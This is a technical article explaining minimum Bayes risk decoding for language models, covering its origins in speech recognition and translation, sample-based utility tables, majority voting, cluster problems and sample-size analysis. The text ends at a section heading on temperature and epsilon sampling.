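# Minimum Bayes risk decoding with a learned utility function, and its use to make training data

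## Why the most probable output is often not the best one

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses one text from the many that a language model could produce. It samples a set of outputs, scores each by its average agreement with the others, and keeps the one with the highest score. Speech researchers developed the idea in the late 1990s, and translation researchers adopted it in 2004. It returned to prominence after 2020, by which time neural networks had replaced the older translation systems. Researchers now also use the ranked outputs as training data. A simpler alternative to MBR decoding is to return the text with the highest probability under the model.

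### Choosing one text from a distribution

A language model is a probability distribution over whole texts. Given an input x, such as a question or a sentence to translate, it assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible output y, and these probabilities sum to one. The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it supplies a probability for every possible next token, given the input and the text so far, and the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

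p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(end | x, y)

The last factor is the probability that the text stops there. The resulting distribution over texts does not specify which one to output. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against the phrase "predict the next best word" because the model produces a full set of probabilities, and selecting from them is a separate decision problem.

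Procedures for making that selection are called decoding methods. Greedy search takes the most probable next token at every step, so it can miss a more probable text that opens with a less likely word. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still counts it among the widely used algorithms. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends each by every possible token, and again keeps only the most probable ones. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so an output with a probability of 1% turns up about once in a hundred samples. Conversational systems in 2026 use sampling, usually after excluding the least likely tokens. Aboulalaâ reports that beam search has disappeared from these systems, though it was the standard method in neural translation for years.

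Greedy and beam search are approximations to maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, which seeks the single most probable output, or mode, of the distribution. Checking every output is infeasible. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) notes that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to twenty tokens than atoms in the observable universe. It was therefore natural to regard the mode as the right target and beam search as the practical substitute for it.

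### What the mode looks like

A sentence usually has many good translations, and a model that has learned this must divide its probability among them. Suppose that forty wordings of a correct translation have a probability of 2% each, one truncated translation has 5%, and the remaining 15% is spread thinly over unrelated errors. The model places 80% of its probability on the right meaning, but MAP decoding returns the truncated sentence because it is the most probable single output.

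The problem gets worse with length. Aboulalaâ compares text to a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but its probability is only about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails is billions of times less probable, but there are so many of them that together they make up 13% of all outcomes, and someone watching the coin would expect to see a sequence like these. The all-heads sequence is therefore the mode but is unrepresentative. The counterpart in text is a passage in which every word is the most predictable one, and such passages tend to be short, bland or repetitive.

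Stahlberg and Byrne showed how bad the mode of a real translation model could be by computing it exactly. Each added token can only lower the probability of a text, so their search could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. They used this search to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and scored the results with BLEU. BLEU is a metric, an automatic procedure for scoring outputs. It counts the word sequences that an output shares with a reference translation, which is written by a human and treated as the correct answer. Beam search scored 30.3 and greedy search 29.3. Exact search scored 2.1, because the most probable translation was the empty string for 51.8% of the sentences.

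Beam search did well because it often failed to find the most probable output, missing it for 57.7% of sentences with a beam of ten. A stronger model reduced the share of sentences whose most probable output was empty, but only to 25.8%. Banning very short outputs did not help much either, because exact search then returned translations only slightly longer than the minimum. Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, which they thought did not properly account for whether a translation conveys the content of its source.

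Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute most of the problem to the decision rule. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions, then drew 1,000 samples per input and added up the probability of the distinct translations. On sentences held out from the training data, the samples covered an average of 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair. On separate test data, they covered 6.9% to 9.1% for German and 0.2% to 0.9% for Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training text. The share of test inputs for which all 1,000 samples were different ranged from 41.5% (German to English) to 87.3% (Sinhala to English). Because the probability was spread so thinly, Eikema and Aziz called the mode, the single most probable translation, "essentially arbitrary".

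The samples Eikema and Aziz drew also show how a model can be useful even when its most probable output is empty. The empty string appeared at least once in 1,000 draws for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test inputs, averaging 1.2 times when it did. It can therefore be the most probable single output while making up only about a thousandth of what the model produces. Beam search outputs were also rare, and were missing from the 1,000 samples for about half of the German test inputs and more than nine in ten of the Nepali and Sinhala ones. In sentence length and word patterns, the random samples were reasonably close to human translations, while beam search outputs were usually too short and differed more from the human translations.

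This is good evidence that the mode is a poor summary of a translation model. The model is still partly at fault, since any probability it gives to an empty translation is an error, and the extremely flat distributions for Nepali and Sinhala must come partly from training on too little data. A later reply, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), accepts that critics should judge the whole distribution, but examines what causes bad modes and whether MAP-type methods are still useful despite them.

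The models of 2020 were small and translated single sentences. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested whether probability indicates correctness in more recent open models of up to 8 billion parameters, using six benchmarks covering mathematics, code, medicine and other subjects. Across different questions, answers with higher probability were often correct. But decoding involves choosing between answers to the same question, and with 32 samples per question, the correlation between probability and correctness centred on zero. Only a set of mathematics problems had a positive average. Settings that produced more probable outputs did not reliably produce more accurate ones. The failure in these models is milder than an empty translation, but probability is still a weak guide to which of several plausible answers is right.

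### The least expected loss

Statistical decision theory offers another way to choose. It deals with situations where a person must act without knowing the true state of the world, and each combination of action and state carries a loss. In this theory, the best action is the one with the smallest average loss, where each possible state is weighted by its probability. That average is the expected loss, or Bayes risk, which gives the method its name.

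In text generation the action is the output y, and the unknown state is the right answer r. The model's own distribution supplies the probabilities. If L(y, r) is the loss from returning y when r was right, the rule is to choose the y that minimises

Σᵣ p(r | x) L(y, r)

An equivalent version uses a utility function u(y, r), which measures how good y is if r is the right answer. With u = 1 − L, the output with the least expected loss is also the one with the greatest expected utility. Speech researchers mostly wrote about losses, and recent work on language models mostly uses utilities.

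MAP decoding is the special case where the loss is 0 if y matches r exactly and 1 otherwise. The expected loss of y is then 1 − p(y | x), which is lowest for the most probable output. Under this loss, a translation that differs from r only by a harmless synonym is as bad as gibberish. That is reasonable for recognising a handwritten digit, where there are ten possible answers and a near miss has no value, but it is hard to defend for translation.

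In the example of the forty wordings, a utility that gives partial credit reverses the result. If the utility is 1 for two identical outputs, 0.8 for two different correct wordings, and 0 for every other pair, each correct wording has an expected utility of 0.02 × 1 + 0.78 × 0.8, or about 0.64. The truncated sentence has an expected utility of 0.05, since no other output resembles it. The correct wordings score higher because each one adds to the expected utility of the others.

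Minimum Bayes risk decoding takes both the probabilities and the "right answers" from the model, so if most of the model's outputs share an error, it will choose an output with that error. Eikema and Aziz recommend it when one trusts a model "in expectation but not its mode in particular".

Averaging also has a weakness when valid answers fall into separate groups. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer with a faulty router. The prompt asks for either a list of repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. MBR decoding with a standard similarity measure selected a mixture of the two, which slightly resembled every sample but broke the instruction. Translation is less prone to this problem because the source sentence constrains the answer, which is one reason MBR decoding has its strongest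 record there.

### From speech recognition to neural translation

The rule entered language technology through speech recognition. Recognisers returned the most probable transcript, which minimises the chance of any error in the sentence, but researchers graded them on the number of wrong words. *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring* (Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub, 1997) showed that choosing the most probable transcript was not optimal for that measure and proposed minimising the expected number of word errors directly. *Task dependent loss functions in speech recognition* (Goel and Byrne, 1999) described the general strategy of taking the loss from whatever measure the task uses. Goel and Byrne's 2000 journal article on minimum Bayes risk speech recognition became the usual citation for this strategy.

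The loss in this work was typically edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one transcript into another. *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Goel, Kumar and Byrne, 2004) distinguished the set of strings the recogniser may return from the set used as evidence about what the speaker said. Strings in the first set are now called candidates. Those in the second are called pseudo-references, which are model outputs that stand in for a human-written answer. The same strings can be used as both.

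Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, extended the method to translation. They took an existing system's 1,000 best translations of each Chinese news sentence and re-ranked them under several losses to find what they called a consensus translation. Using 1 − BLEU as the loss raised the BLEU score from 31.2 to 31.5, and using word error rate lowered that rate from 64.9% to 64.3%. Neither gain exceeded the margins that Kumar and Byrne gave at 70% confidence. On three of the four measures they tested, the loss based on that measure gave the best result. Re-ranking under one loss usually improved the other measures slightly too. The two exceptions were that re-ranking for BLEU raised word error rate to 65.1%, and that a loss comparing grammatical structure lowered BLEU to 30.7. Later work searched lattices instead of lists, which are compact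 graphs that encode far more translations. The online survey page *Minimum Bayes Risk* lists 17 publications on the method in statistical translation, the newest from 2012.

Neural translation at first made little use of minimum Bayes risk decoding. The few attempts took their candidates from beam search and needed very large beams, and Eikema and Aziz argued that this brought back the unrepresentative outputs the method was meant to avoid. They instead used 30 random samples as both candidates and pseudo-references. Their utility function was METEOR, which, unlike BLEU, gives well-defined scores for single sentences. They also graded the final translations with METEOR, with the following results on test data.

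| Direction | One random sample | Beam search | MBR decoding | Best of the 30 samples, judged by the human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 20.5 | 34.9 | 31.5 | 35.7 |
| German to English | 26.6 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 41.0 |
| English to Nepali | 30.6 | 31.3 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Nepali to English | 12.8 | 17.2 | 16.6 | 20.1 |
| English to Sinhala | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 | 36.8 |
| Sinhala to English | 13.7 | 18.4 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

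MBR decoding did much better than a random sample in every direction, but it beat beam search only when translating into Nepali and Sinhala, and it lost clearly on German. The comparison also somewhat favours MBR, since the same metric chose and graded the translations. The last column is more promising, because in all six directions the 30 samples included translations good enough to beat beam search if a better utility function could find them. Müller and Sennrich (2021) soon studied the method's behaviour in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, and other groups replaced METEOR with neural metrics trained on human ratings. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) brought the method back to speech recognition.

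All of this work uses the rule only to pick the output that a user will see, and the system repeats the sampling and comparison for every new input. The same ranking can also supply training data. The outputs that the rule selects can be used for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. Preference training uses pairs of outputs for the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, used one score both to choose responses and to build training data. The score added a response's average agreement with the other samples to its rating by a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences. It chose better responses than either part alone in a wide range of settings. Models trained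 on preference pairs built with the combined score also outperformed models trained on pairs built from the reward model's ratings alone.

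## How the selection rule works

Minimum Bayes risk decoding scores every possible output y by its expected utility under the model,

U(y) = Σᵣ p(r | x) u(y, r)

and returns the output with the highest score. Nobody can apply this exact rule to a language model. The sum runs over every text the model could produce, and the search for the best y runs over the same endless set, so *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) calls the problem "doubly intractable". In practice, a small set of samples stands in for both.

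### From samples to a table of utilities

The usual procedure starts by drawing N outputs y₁, …, y_N from the model. The same N outputs serve as candidates and as pseudo-references. They label the rows and columns of a table, and the entry in row i and column j is u(yᵢ, yⱼ), the utility of candidate i if sample j is the right answer. The average of row i estimates the expected utility of candidate i:

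Û(yᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ)

The rule returns the sample with the highest row average. The model's probabilities no longer appear in the formula because the sampling already accounts for them. An output with a probability of 0.30 fills about 30% of the columns, so repeated samples must each keep their own column. The averages also rank all the other samples.

Suppose a model has only four possible outputs, A, B, C and D. B, C and D are similar to one another, and A resembles none of them. The table lists the utility of each candidate against each possible right answer.

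| Candidate | Probability | A is right | B is right | C is right | D is right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.695 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.675 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.635 |

The last column weights each utility by the probability of the right answer:

- A: 0.30 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.44
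- B: 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.695
- C: 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.675
- D: 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.635

The rule selects B and ranks the most probable output last. B and C are equally probable, but B ranks higher because it is closer to D.

Suppose the probabilities are unknown and the five samples are A, A, B, C and D. The row averages are 0.52 for each copy of A, 0.62 for B, 0.60 for C and 0.58 for D. The order is correct, although the gap between B and A has shrunk from 0.255 to 0.10. With a less lucky draw of A, A, A, B and C, A would average 0.68 and be selected, so the number of samples matters.

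Each row contains one comparison of a sample with itself. If this self-utility is the same number c for every output, it cannot change the ranking. A candidate's full row average is (c + (N − 1)T) / N, where T is its average over the other N − 1 columns, so the full average rises whenever T rises. In the five-sample table, leaving out the self-comparisons lowers the averages to 0.40, 0.525, 0.50 and 0.475 but does not change their order. *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Jinnai and Ariu, 2024) assumes a constant self-utility and so counts N(N − 1) comparisons instead of N². With a learned metric, self-utility may vary slightly, and a text with an unusually high self-utility gains an advantage equal to the excess divided by N.

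### Separate candidates and pseudo-references

Using the same samples as both candidates and pseudo-references is convenient, but the two roles have different requirements. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, point out that the pseudo-references should represent the whole distribution, because they are used to estimate an average over it. The candidates only need to include some good outputs, and poor ones waste computation. Papers that separate the two often call them the hypothesis set and the evidence set, or candidates and support hypotheses. With separate sets, the table is rectangular, and its size is the number of candidates times the number of pseudo-references (*Quit While You're Ahead*, 2026).

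The choice of pseudo-references affects whether the estimate is correct on average. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, compared three sources: ancestral sampling, which draws every token from the model's unaltered probabilities; nucleus sampling, which first discards the least likely tokens; and the output list of beam search. Measured against accurate estimates from 1,000 ancestral samples, scores based on nucleus samples or beam outputs were systematically off, while those based on ancestral samples were not. In the four-output example, if the only pseudo-references were A and B (the first two rows of the table), supplied by beam search, each would score 0.6 and B's lead over A would vanish. Beam search and nucleus sampling can still be useful for generating candidates, since they produce small sets of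 promising translations and the rule can filter out the odd ones.

### Majority voting as a special case

B wins in the example because the utility gives partial credit. Under exact match, the all-or-nothing utility that turns the rule into MAP decoding, the expected utilities equal the probabilities (0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20), so the rule returns A. For long texts, exact match is of little use when estimated from samples, because samples seldom repeat, and if none repeat, every row has the same average of 1/N.

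Exact match makes more sense for short answers. Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, samples several texts in which a model reasons before answering, then returns the most frequent final answer. Bertsch and colleagues showed that this is minimum Bayes risk decoding with a utility of 1 when two final answers match and 0 when they differ. Voting finds the answer with the highest total probability across all the lines of reasoning that lead to it. Suppose that A, B, C and D are worked solutions to an arithmetic problem, and that A ends in 12 while the others end in 15. The expected utility is 0.30 for A and 0.70 for each of the others, so the rule returns 15, although the most probable text ends in 12.

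This connection explains why Wang and colleagues found that voting worked better with sampled texts than with beam search outputs: votes from unaltered samples give an unbiased estimate of each answer's probability, unlike votes from beam search outputs. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* uses the same connection to interpret the "consensus" results for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. The general rule corresponds to range voting, an election system in which each voter scores every candidate and the candidate with the highest total wins. The pseudo-references act as the voters, and majority voting is the version in which each voter can support only one answer.

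Voting does not always improve on a single answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, drew 20 answers per question from four open models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with one answer each. For every model, the error rate of the most frequent answer differed from that of greedy search by at most 0.2 percentage points.

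### When most samples share an error

In the four-output example, suppose A is the only correct translation, and B, C and D all mistranslate the same word. The utilities don't change, so the rule still selects B. Drawing more samples makes it more certain to select B, because the estimates approach 0.695 for B and 0.44 for A. The same happens in the arithmetic problem if 12 is the right answer. A single sample is correct 30% of the time, a vote among three samples 21.6% of the time, and a vote among eleven only 7.8% of the time.

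*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses "backfire" for problems on which a vote among 64 samples is less accurate than one sample. With small models, this happened on most of the hard science problems in the study. Two easily computed signals failed to identify in advance which problems to vote on: the share of samples behind the leading answer, and the model's uncertainty about individual tokens.

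Agreement between samples is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct when a model reasons at length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in otherwise unchanged models and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. With reasoning on, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. The overall harm was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which the samples differed enough for a vote to matter. In 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, weighting the votes by the model's confidence never beat plain majority voting after correction for the number of tests.

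The alternative is to overrule the majority, which is also risky. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) distinguishes rescues, where a right answer replaces a wrong majority answer, from regressions, where the reverse happens. A rescue requires finding the correct answer and recognising it. In the example, A is already among the samples, but a method that prefers isolated outputs like A would also overturn many correct majorities. Minimum Bayes risk decoding cannot tell these cases apart because it uses only the samples and their similarities.

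### The selected output as the centre of the samples

The rule also has a geometric interpretation, in which outputs are points and similar outputs are close together. Jinnai and Ariu observed that finding the highest row average is then the same as finding the medoid, the member of a set with the smallest total distance to the other members. The distance here is the negative of the utility. Adding a constant to every distance doesn't change which output is the medoid, so we can use 1 − u, which puts B 0.1 from C, 0.2 from D and 0.8 from A. B's average distance to the right answer, weighted by probability, is 0.305, the lowest of the four. A has a higher probability, but its average distance is larger because it is 0.8 from every other output.

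Jinnai and colleagues proved a related result using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. When the target is a single output, all the probability must move there, so the Wasserstein distance is the average distance to that output. The rule therefore picks the sample that best represents the whole set under the chosen utility. Jinnai and colleagues also tested the geometric picture on 128 responses to each of 1,000 instructions. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured utility as the similarity between embeddings. Responses further from the centre tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.57 when they kept two dimensions of the embeddings and −0.85 when they kept ten. Some correlation was inevitable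 because the utility and the distance were both calculated from the same embeddings.

The rule selects the sample closest to the centre of the model's own distribution. Jinnai (2025), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, gives the example of a model that tends to write sentences that are too short, in which case the selected sample will be too short as well.

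A medoid must be one of the samples, whereas a mean can lie between them. Tomov and colleagues used this difference for answers with a simple structure, such as a list of all the correct answers to a question. If the loss counts wrongly included and wrongly omitted items, the best list contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples, even if no sample is exactly that list. For all four models, this list had fewer such mistakes on average than the best single sample. The largest reduction was from 0.838 to 0.729, and the smallest was from 0.551 to 0.525. F1, a score that balances missing items against superfluous ones, improved by at most 0.006.

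The constructed answer can also be empty. If one sample names the Pacific, another the Atlantic and a third the Indian Ocean, no item has a majority, so the best list is empty. Tomov and colleagues regard this as a sensible way to abstain. Ordinary prose has no comparable formula for combining samples into a new text. In their translation experiment, they calculated an average embedding, but to compute a standard quality score they had to use the sampled translation nearest to it. That score barely differed from the score for ordinary minimum Bayes risk decoding.

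The geometric picture has limits because, as Jinnai notes, many utilities are not true distances. The score can change when the two texts swap places, and two texts that are both close to a third may be far from each other. A more practical problem is that the samples may have no single centre.

### Valid answers in several clusters

The faulty-router prompt had two kinds of valid answer, repair steps and an email, and the rule selected a mixture of them. Eikema and colleagues explain the mixture with a distribution of numbers that has two peaks, where the best choice depends on the shape of the utility. If the utility is the negative squared error, the best choice is the mean, which lies between the peaks where there is little probability. If the utility drops quickly towards zero with distance, the best choice is the top of the larger peak, because distant samples have almost no influence.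 The score then works like an estimate of how densely the samples cluster around a candidate. Bertsch and colleagues make this link explicit by comparing the rule to kernel density estimation, a standard method for estimating a distribution from samples.

To measure how often compromise is a problem, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of responses, each divided into known clusters of 25. A third of the sets varied the purpose of a reply in a conversation, such as asking a question or giving an instruction. Another third varied the emotion, and the rest varied the format, such as a list or a table. They checked whether the rule would have selected the same response from that response's cluster alone, a property they call cluster optimality. A response picked at random would pass 4% of the time. The rule passed 36.3% of the time with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual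 tokens, and 48.3% with BLEURT, a network trained on human ratings. A failure means that samples from other clusters changed the choice, though the selected response may still be good.

The paper's three repairs all change the utility and leave the averaging alone. The first, called utility cut-off, ignores weak similarities:

u_cut(y, r) = u(y, r) if u(y, r) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold τ was 0.918 for BERTScore and 0.512 for BLEURT. The second repair sorts the samples into clusters and applies the ordinary rule within the largest one, C*. This is equivalent to using

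u_cl(y, r) = u(y, r) if y and r both belong to C*, and 0 otherwise

The clusters come from an embedding model that Eikema and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled examples, so that responses with the same structure lie close together. A standard algorithm proposes between two and six clusters, and the method treats all samples as one cluster if the division is not clear enough. The third repair avoids firm boundaries and multiplies each utility by the structural similarity s(y, r) of the two embeddings:

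u_emb(y, r) = u(y, r) × s(y, r)

The similarity s runs from 0 to 1, and setting values below 0.918 to zero improved the results.

An invented example with six samples shows the effect. Two are lists of repair steps, three are emails and one is a mixture. The utility is 1 for a sample against itself, 0.8 for two different samples of the same kind, 0.2 for a list and an email, and 0.6 for the mixture and any other sample. For the third repair, the structural similarity is 1 for samples of the same kind, 0.1 for a list and an email, and 0.5 for the mixture and any other sample.

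| Sample | Standard utility | Cut-off at 0.7 | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each list | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Each email | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Mixture | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

The standard rule picks the mixture because the mixture shares something with every sample. Either change makes the rule pick the emails instead, and so does restricting the choice to the largest cluster.

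On the test portion of the constructed sets, the cut-off raised cluster optimality by an average of 11.7 percentage points with BERTScore and 5.6 with BLEURT. Clustering raised it by 37.3 and 27.7 points, and structural similarity by 38.7 and 29.3, but both methods had an advantage because they used an embedding model trained on the same three kinds of structure. In a harder test on ordinary prompts without labels, Eikema and colleagues drew 30 responses per prompt from OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and used BERTScore as the base utility. A model judge then compared each selected response with one from an older OpenAI model, which was text-davinci-003 for the AlpacaEval prompts and GPT-4o for MT-Bench. The table shows the share of comparisons that the selected response won.

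| Benchmark | Standard rule | Cut-off | Clustering | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, first turn only | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, both turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

The cut-off's gain of 13.7 points on MT-Bench amounts to only 11 more wins, because the benchmark has 80 questions. It did slightly worse than the standard rule in the other two rows. It was also the weakest repair on the constructed sets, which suggests that cluster optimality poorly predicts what the judge will prefer. Eikema and colleagues' explanation implies larger gains on prompts whose responses vary more in structure, but they found no clear trend. Clustering is the only repair that improved on the standard rule in all three rows, by 0.5 to 3.7 points. The case for these methods is therefore strongest for prompts that plainly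 allow several incompatible kinds of answer.

### Utilities that depend on direction

*Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) addresses the other weakness of the geometric picture, that u(y, r) and u(r, y) can differ. For example, BLEU is based on the share of a candidate's words that are found in the reference, where each reference word can be matched only once. The candidate "the cat" scores 100% against the reference "the cat sat on the mat". With the roles reversed, only two of the six words are matched, and the score is 33%. The standard rule uses only the first direction, u(y, r).

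Their method starts by dividing every entry in the utility table by the sum of all entries. The results add up to one, so it is possible to treat them as joint probabilities of a candidate y and a pseudo-reference r. A joint probability factors in two ways, as P(y | r) P(r) or as P(r | y) P(y), and the square root of the product of these two expressions is the joint probability again. Sakai and colleagues attach an adjustable exponent to each of the four factors:

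score(y) = Σᵣ √( P(r | y)^α × P(y)^β × P(y | r)^γ × P(r)^δ )

So far this only rewrites the original table. Calculating P(r | y) from the reversed utility u(r, y) adds new information, while P(y | r) is still calculated from u(y, r). P(r) is the share of the table's total that falls in the column for r, so a larger δ gives more influence to pseudo-references that resemble many candidates.

Sakai and colleagues say that setting α = β = 0 and γ = δ = 1 gives the standard rule, arguing that the square root does not affect the ranking. That would be true if the root were taken of the whole sum, but it is taken of each term, which can change the ranking. For example, terms of 1 and 0 have a larger sum than terms of 0.45 and 0.45 (1 versus 0.9), but their square roots have a smaller sum (1 versus about 1.34). These exponents therefore give the standard rule only if the root is left out.

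The experiments used 256 translations per sentence from a model with 418 million parameters. They covered German, Japanese and Chinese, each to and from English, with two test sets per direction. Sakai and colleagues tried nine values between 0 and 2 for each exponent. The best settings depended mainly on the utility. More weight on the reversed direction lowered results with BLEU and chrF, which compares sequences of characters, but usually improved them with BERTScore. More weight on P(r) improved results with both BLEU and BERTScore. The patterns for BERTScore were similar in summarization and image captioning.

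The method helps when BERTScore is the utility, which is surprising because BERTScore gives the same value in both directions. Any improvement must therefore come from how the method rescales the rows and columns of the table. In the only reported test of tuned exponents on new data, the gain was small. Exponents chosen on the 2022 English-to-German test set raised the chrF score on the 2023 set from 50.05 to 50.18, with chrF also used as the utility. The method takes little compute once the table exists, but for now it is more useful for studying how a utility behaves than for improving translations. It also does not solve the cluster problem, because a mixed answer that resembles everything in one direction will usually do so in the other.

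## How many samples the rule needs and what they cost

The scores in the utility table are estimates, and they become more accurate with more pseudo-references sampled from the model. But drawing more samples requires generating more text and comparing more pairs, so users of the rule have to choose how many to draw.

### How fast the estimate improves

A candidate's score is an average of N utilities. If the pseudo-references are independent samples, the standard error (typical error) of that average is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual utilities. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples.

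The number of pseudo-references needed depends on the gaps between candidates. In the four-output example, B leads A by 0.255 and C by only 0.02. The difference between B's and A's utilities varies widely across pseudo-references (σ = 0.69) because A is the right answer 30% of the time. With 20 separately drawn pseudo-references, the standard error of B's lead over A is 0.155. With 80, it is 0.078, less than a third of the lead. B and C get similar utilities from every pseudo-reference, so the difference between them varies little (σ = 0.08), and 80 pseudo-references are enough to make even their small gap about twice its standard error. If the rule still picks C over B, the loss in expected utility is only 0.02.

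Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, derived a guarantee for the whole procedure. They compare the selected output with the ideal one, which has the highest expected utility when people, not the model, supply the right answers. The shortfall is the regret. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is no larger than

3√(log(1/δ) / N) + (36/N)√(d log d) + 2W

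Here d is the number of values in each text's embedding, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the human one. The first term shrinks as 1/√N, so doubling the samples cuts it by about 30%. The second shrinks faster, and the third does not shrink, because more samples do not change the model's distribution.

The proof assumes that the utility is an inner product, which multiplies the matching values of two embeddings and adds up the results. Similarity between sentence embeddings can be computed this way. COMET and MetricX, two networks trained to predict human ratings of translations, are among the strongest utilities for translation, but they are not inner products. The proof also assumes that the ideal output is among the candidates, which a finite sample cannot ensure.

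The constants in the formula are too large for it to be useful in choosing how many samples to draw. With embeddings of 768 values, a common size, and 1,024 samples, the second term alone is about 2.5, yet the regret can't exceed 1 because utilities in this analysis lie between 0 and 1. Ichihara and colleagues checked the bound in a simulation with 10,000 artificial outputs and d = 4, and ran no experiments on real text. Their result supports the 1/√N trend, but a useful sample size has to be found by experiment.

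### Diversity among the pseudo-references

Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, asked what makes the average score a good estimate of human judgment. Let hᵢ be the score that people would give candidate i, uᵢⱼ its utility against pseudo-reference j, and ūᵢ the average of those utilities. Averaged over all candidates and pseudo-references,

(hᵢ − ūᵢ)² = (hᵢ − uᵢⱼ)² − (ūᵢ − uᵢⱼ)²

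The left side is the error of the score. The first term on the right, bias, measures how far the individual utilities are from the human score. The last term, diversity, measures the spread of the utilities around their average, and it reduces the error.

Suppose people would score a candidate 0.7, and two pseudo-references give it utilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The average is 0.65 and the squared error is 0.0025, which equals a bias of 0.025 minus a diversity of 0.0225. If the utilities are instead 0.3 and 1.0, diversity rises to 0.1225, but bias rises to 0.125, so the error is still 0.0025. Greater spread helps only when the individual errors have opposite signs and cancel. Kamigaito and colleagues proved that bias and diversity share a component, so it is hard to raise diversity without also raising bias, and that diversity approaches zero as bias does.

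They also used information theory to study the number of samples. In general, adding samples does not guarantee a better choice. If the samples are independent given the right answer, more of them cannot hurt, but each new one adds less than the one before. In their experiments they kept 64 candidates per input and varied only the number of pseudo-references, which they drew by ancestral sampling. They used COMET as the utility for translation and BERTScore for summaries and image captions, and evaluated the results with the same metrics.

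| Dataset | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English to German | 85.7 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| Translation, English to Russian | 87.4 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Dialogue summaries (SAMSum) | 28.6 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 29.7 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 54.2 | 55.2 | 55.7 | 56.0 | 56.1 |
| Image captions (MSCOCO) | 54.9 | 55.8 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Image captions (NoCaps) | 42.9 | 45.3 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 48.6 |

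For translation, four pseudo-references did almost as well as 64. On NoCaps, the score rose by 5.7 points and was still increasing. The number of samples needed therefore depends on the task, though most of the gain comes from the first samples.

Diversity can also come from the utility function. Kamigaito and colleagues trained eight copies of each metric from different random starting points and averaged their scores. With 64 pseudo-references, this added 0.1 to 0.4 points but required eight times as many utility calls.

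### Temperature and epsilon sampling

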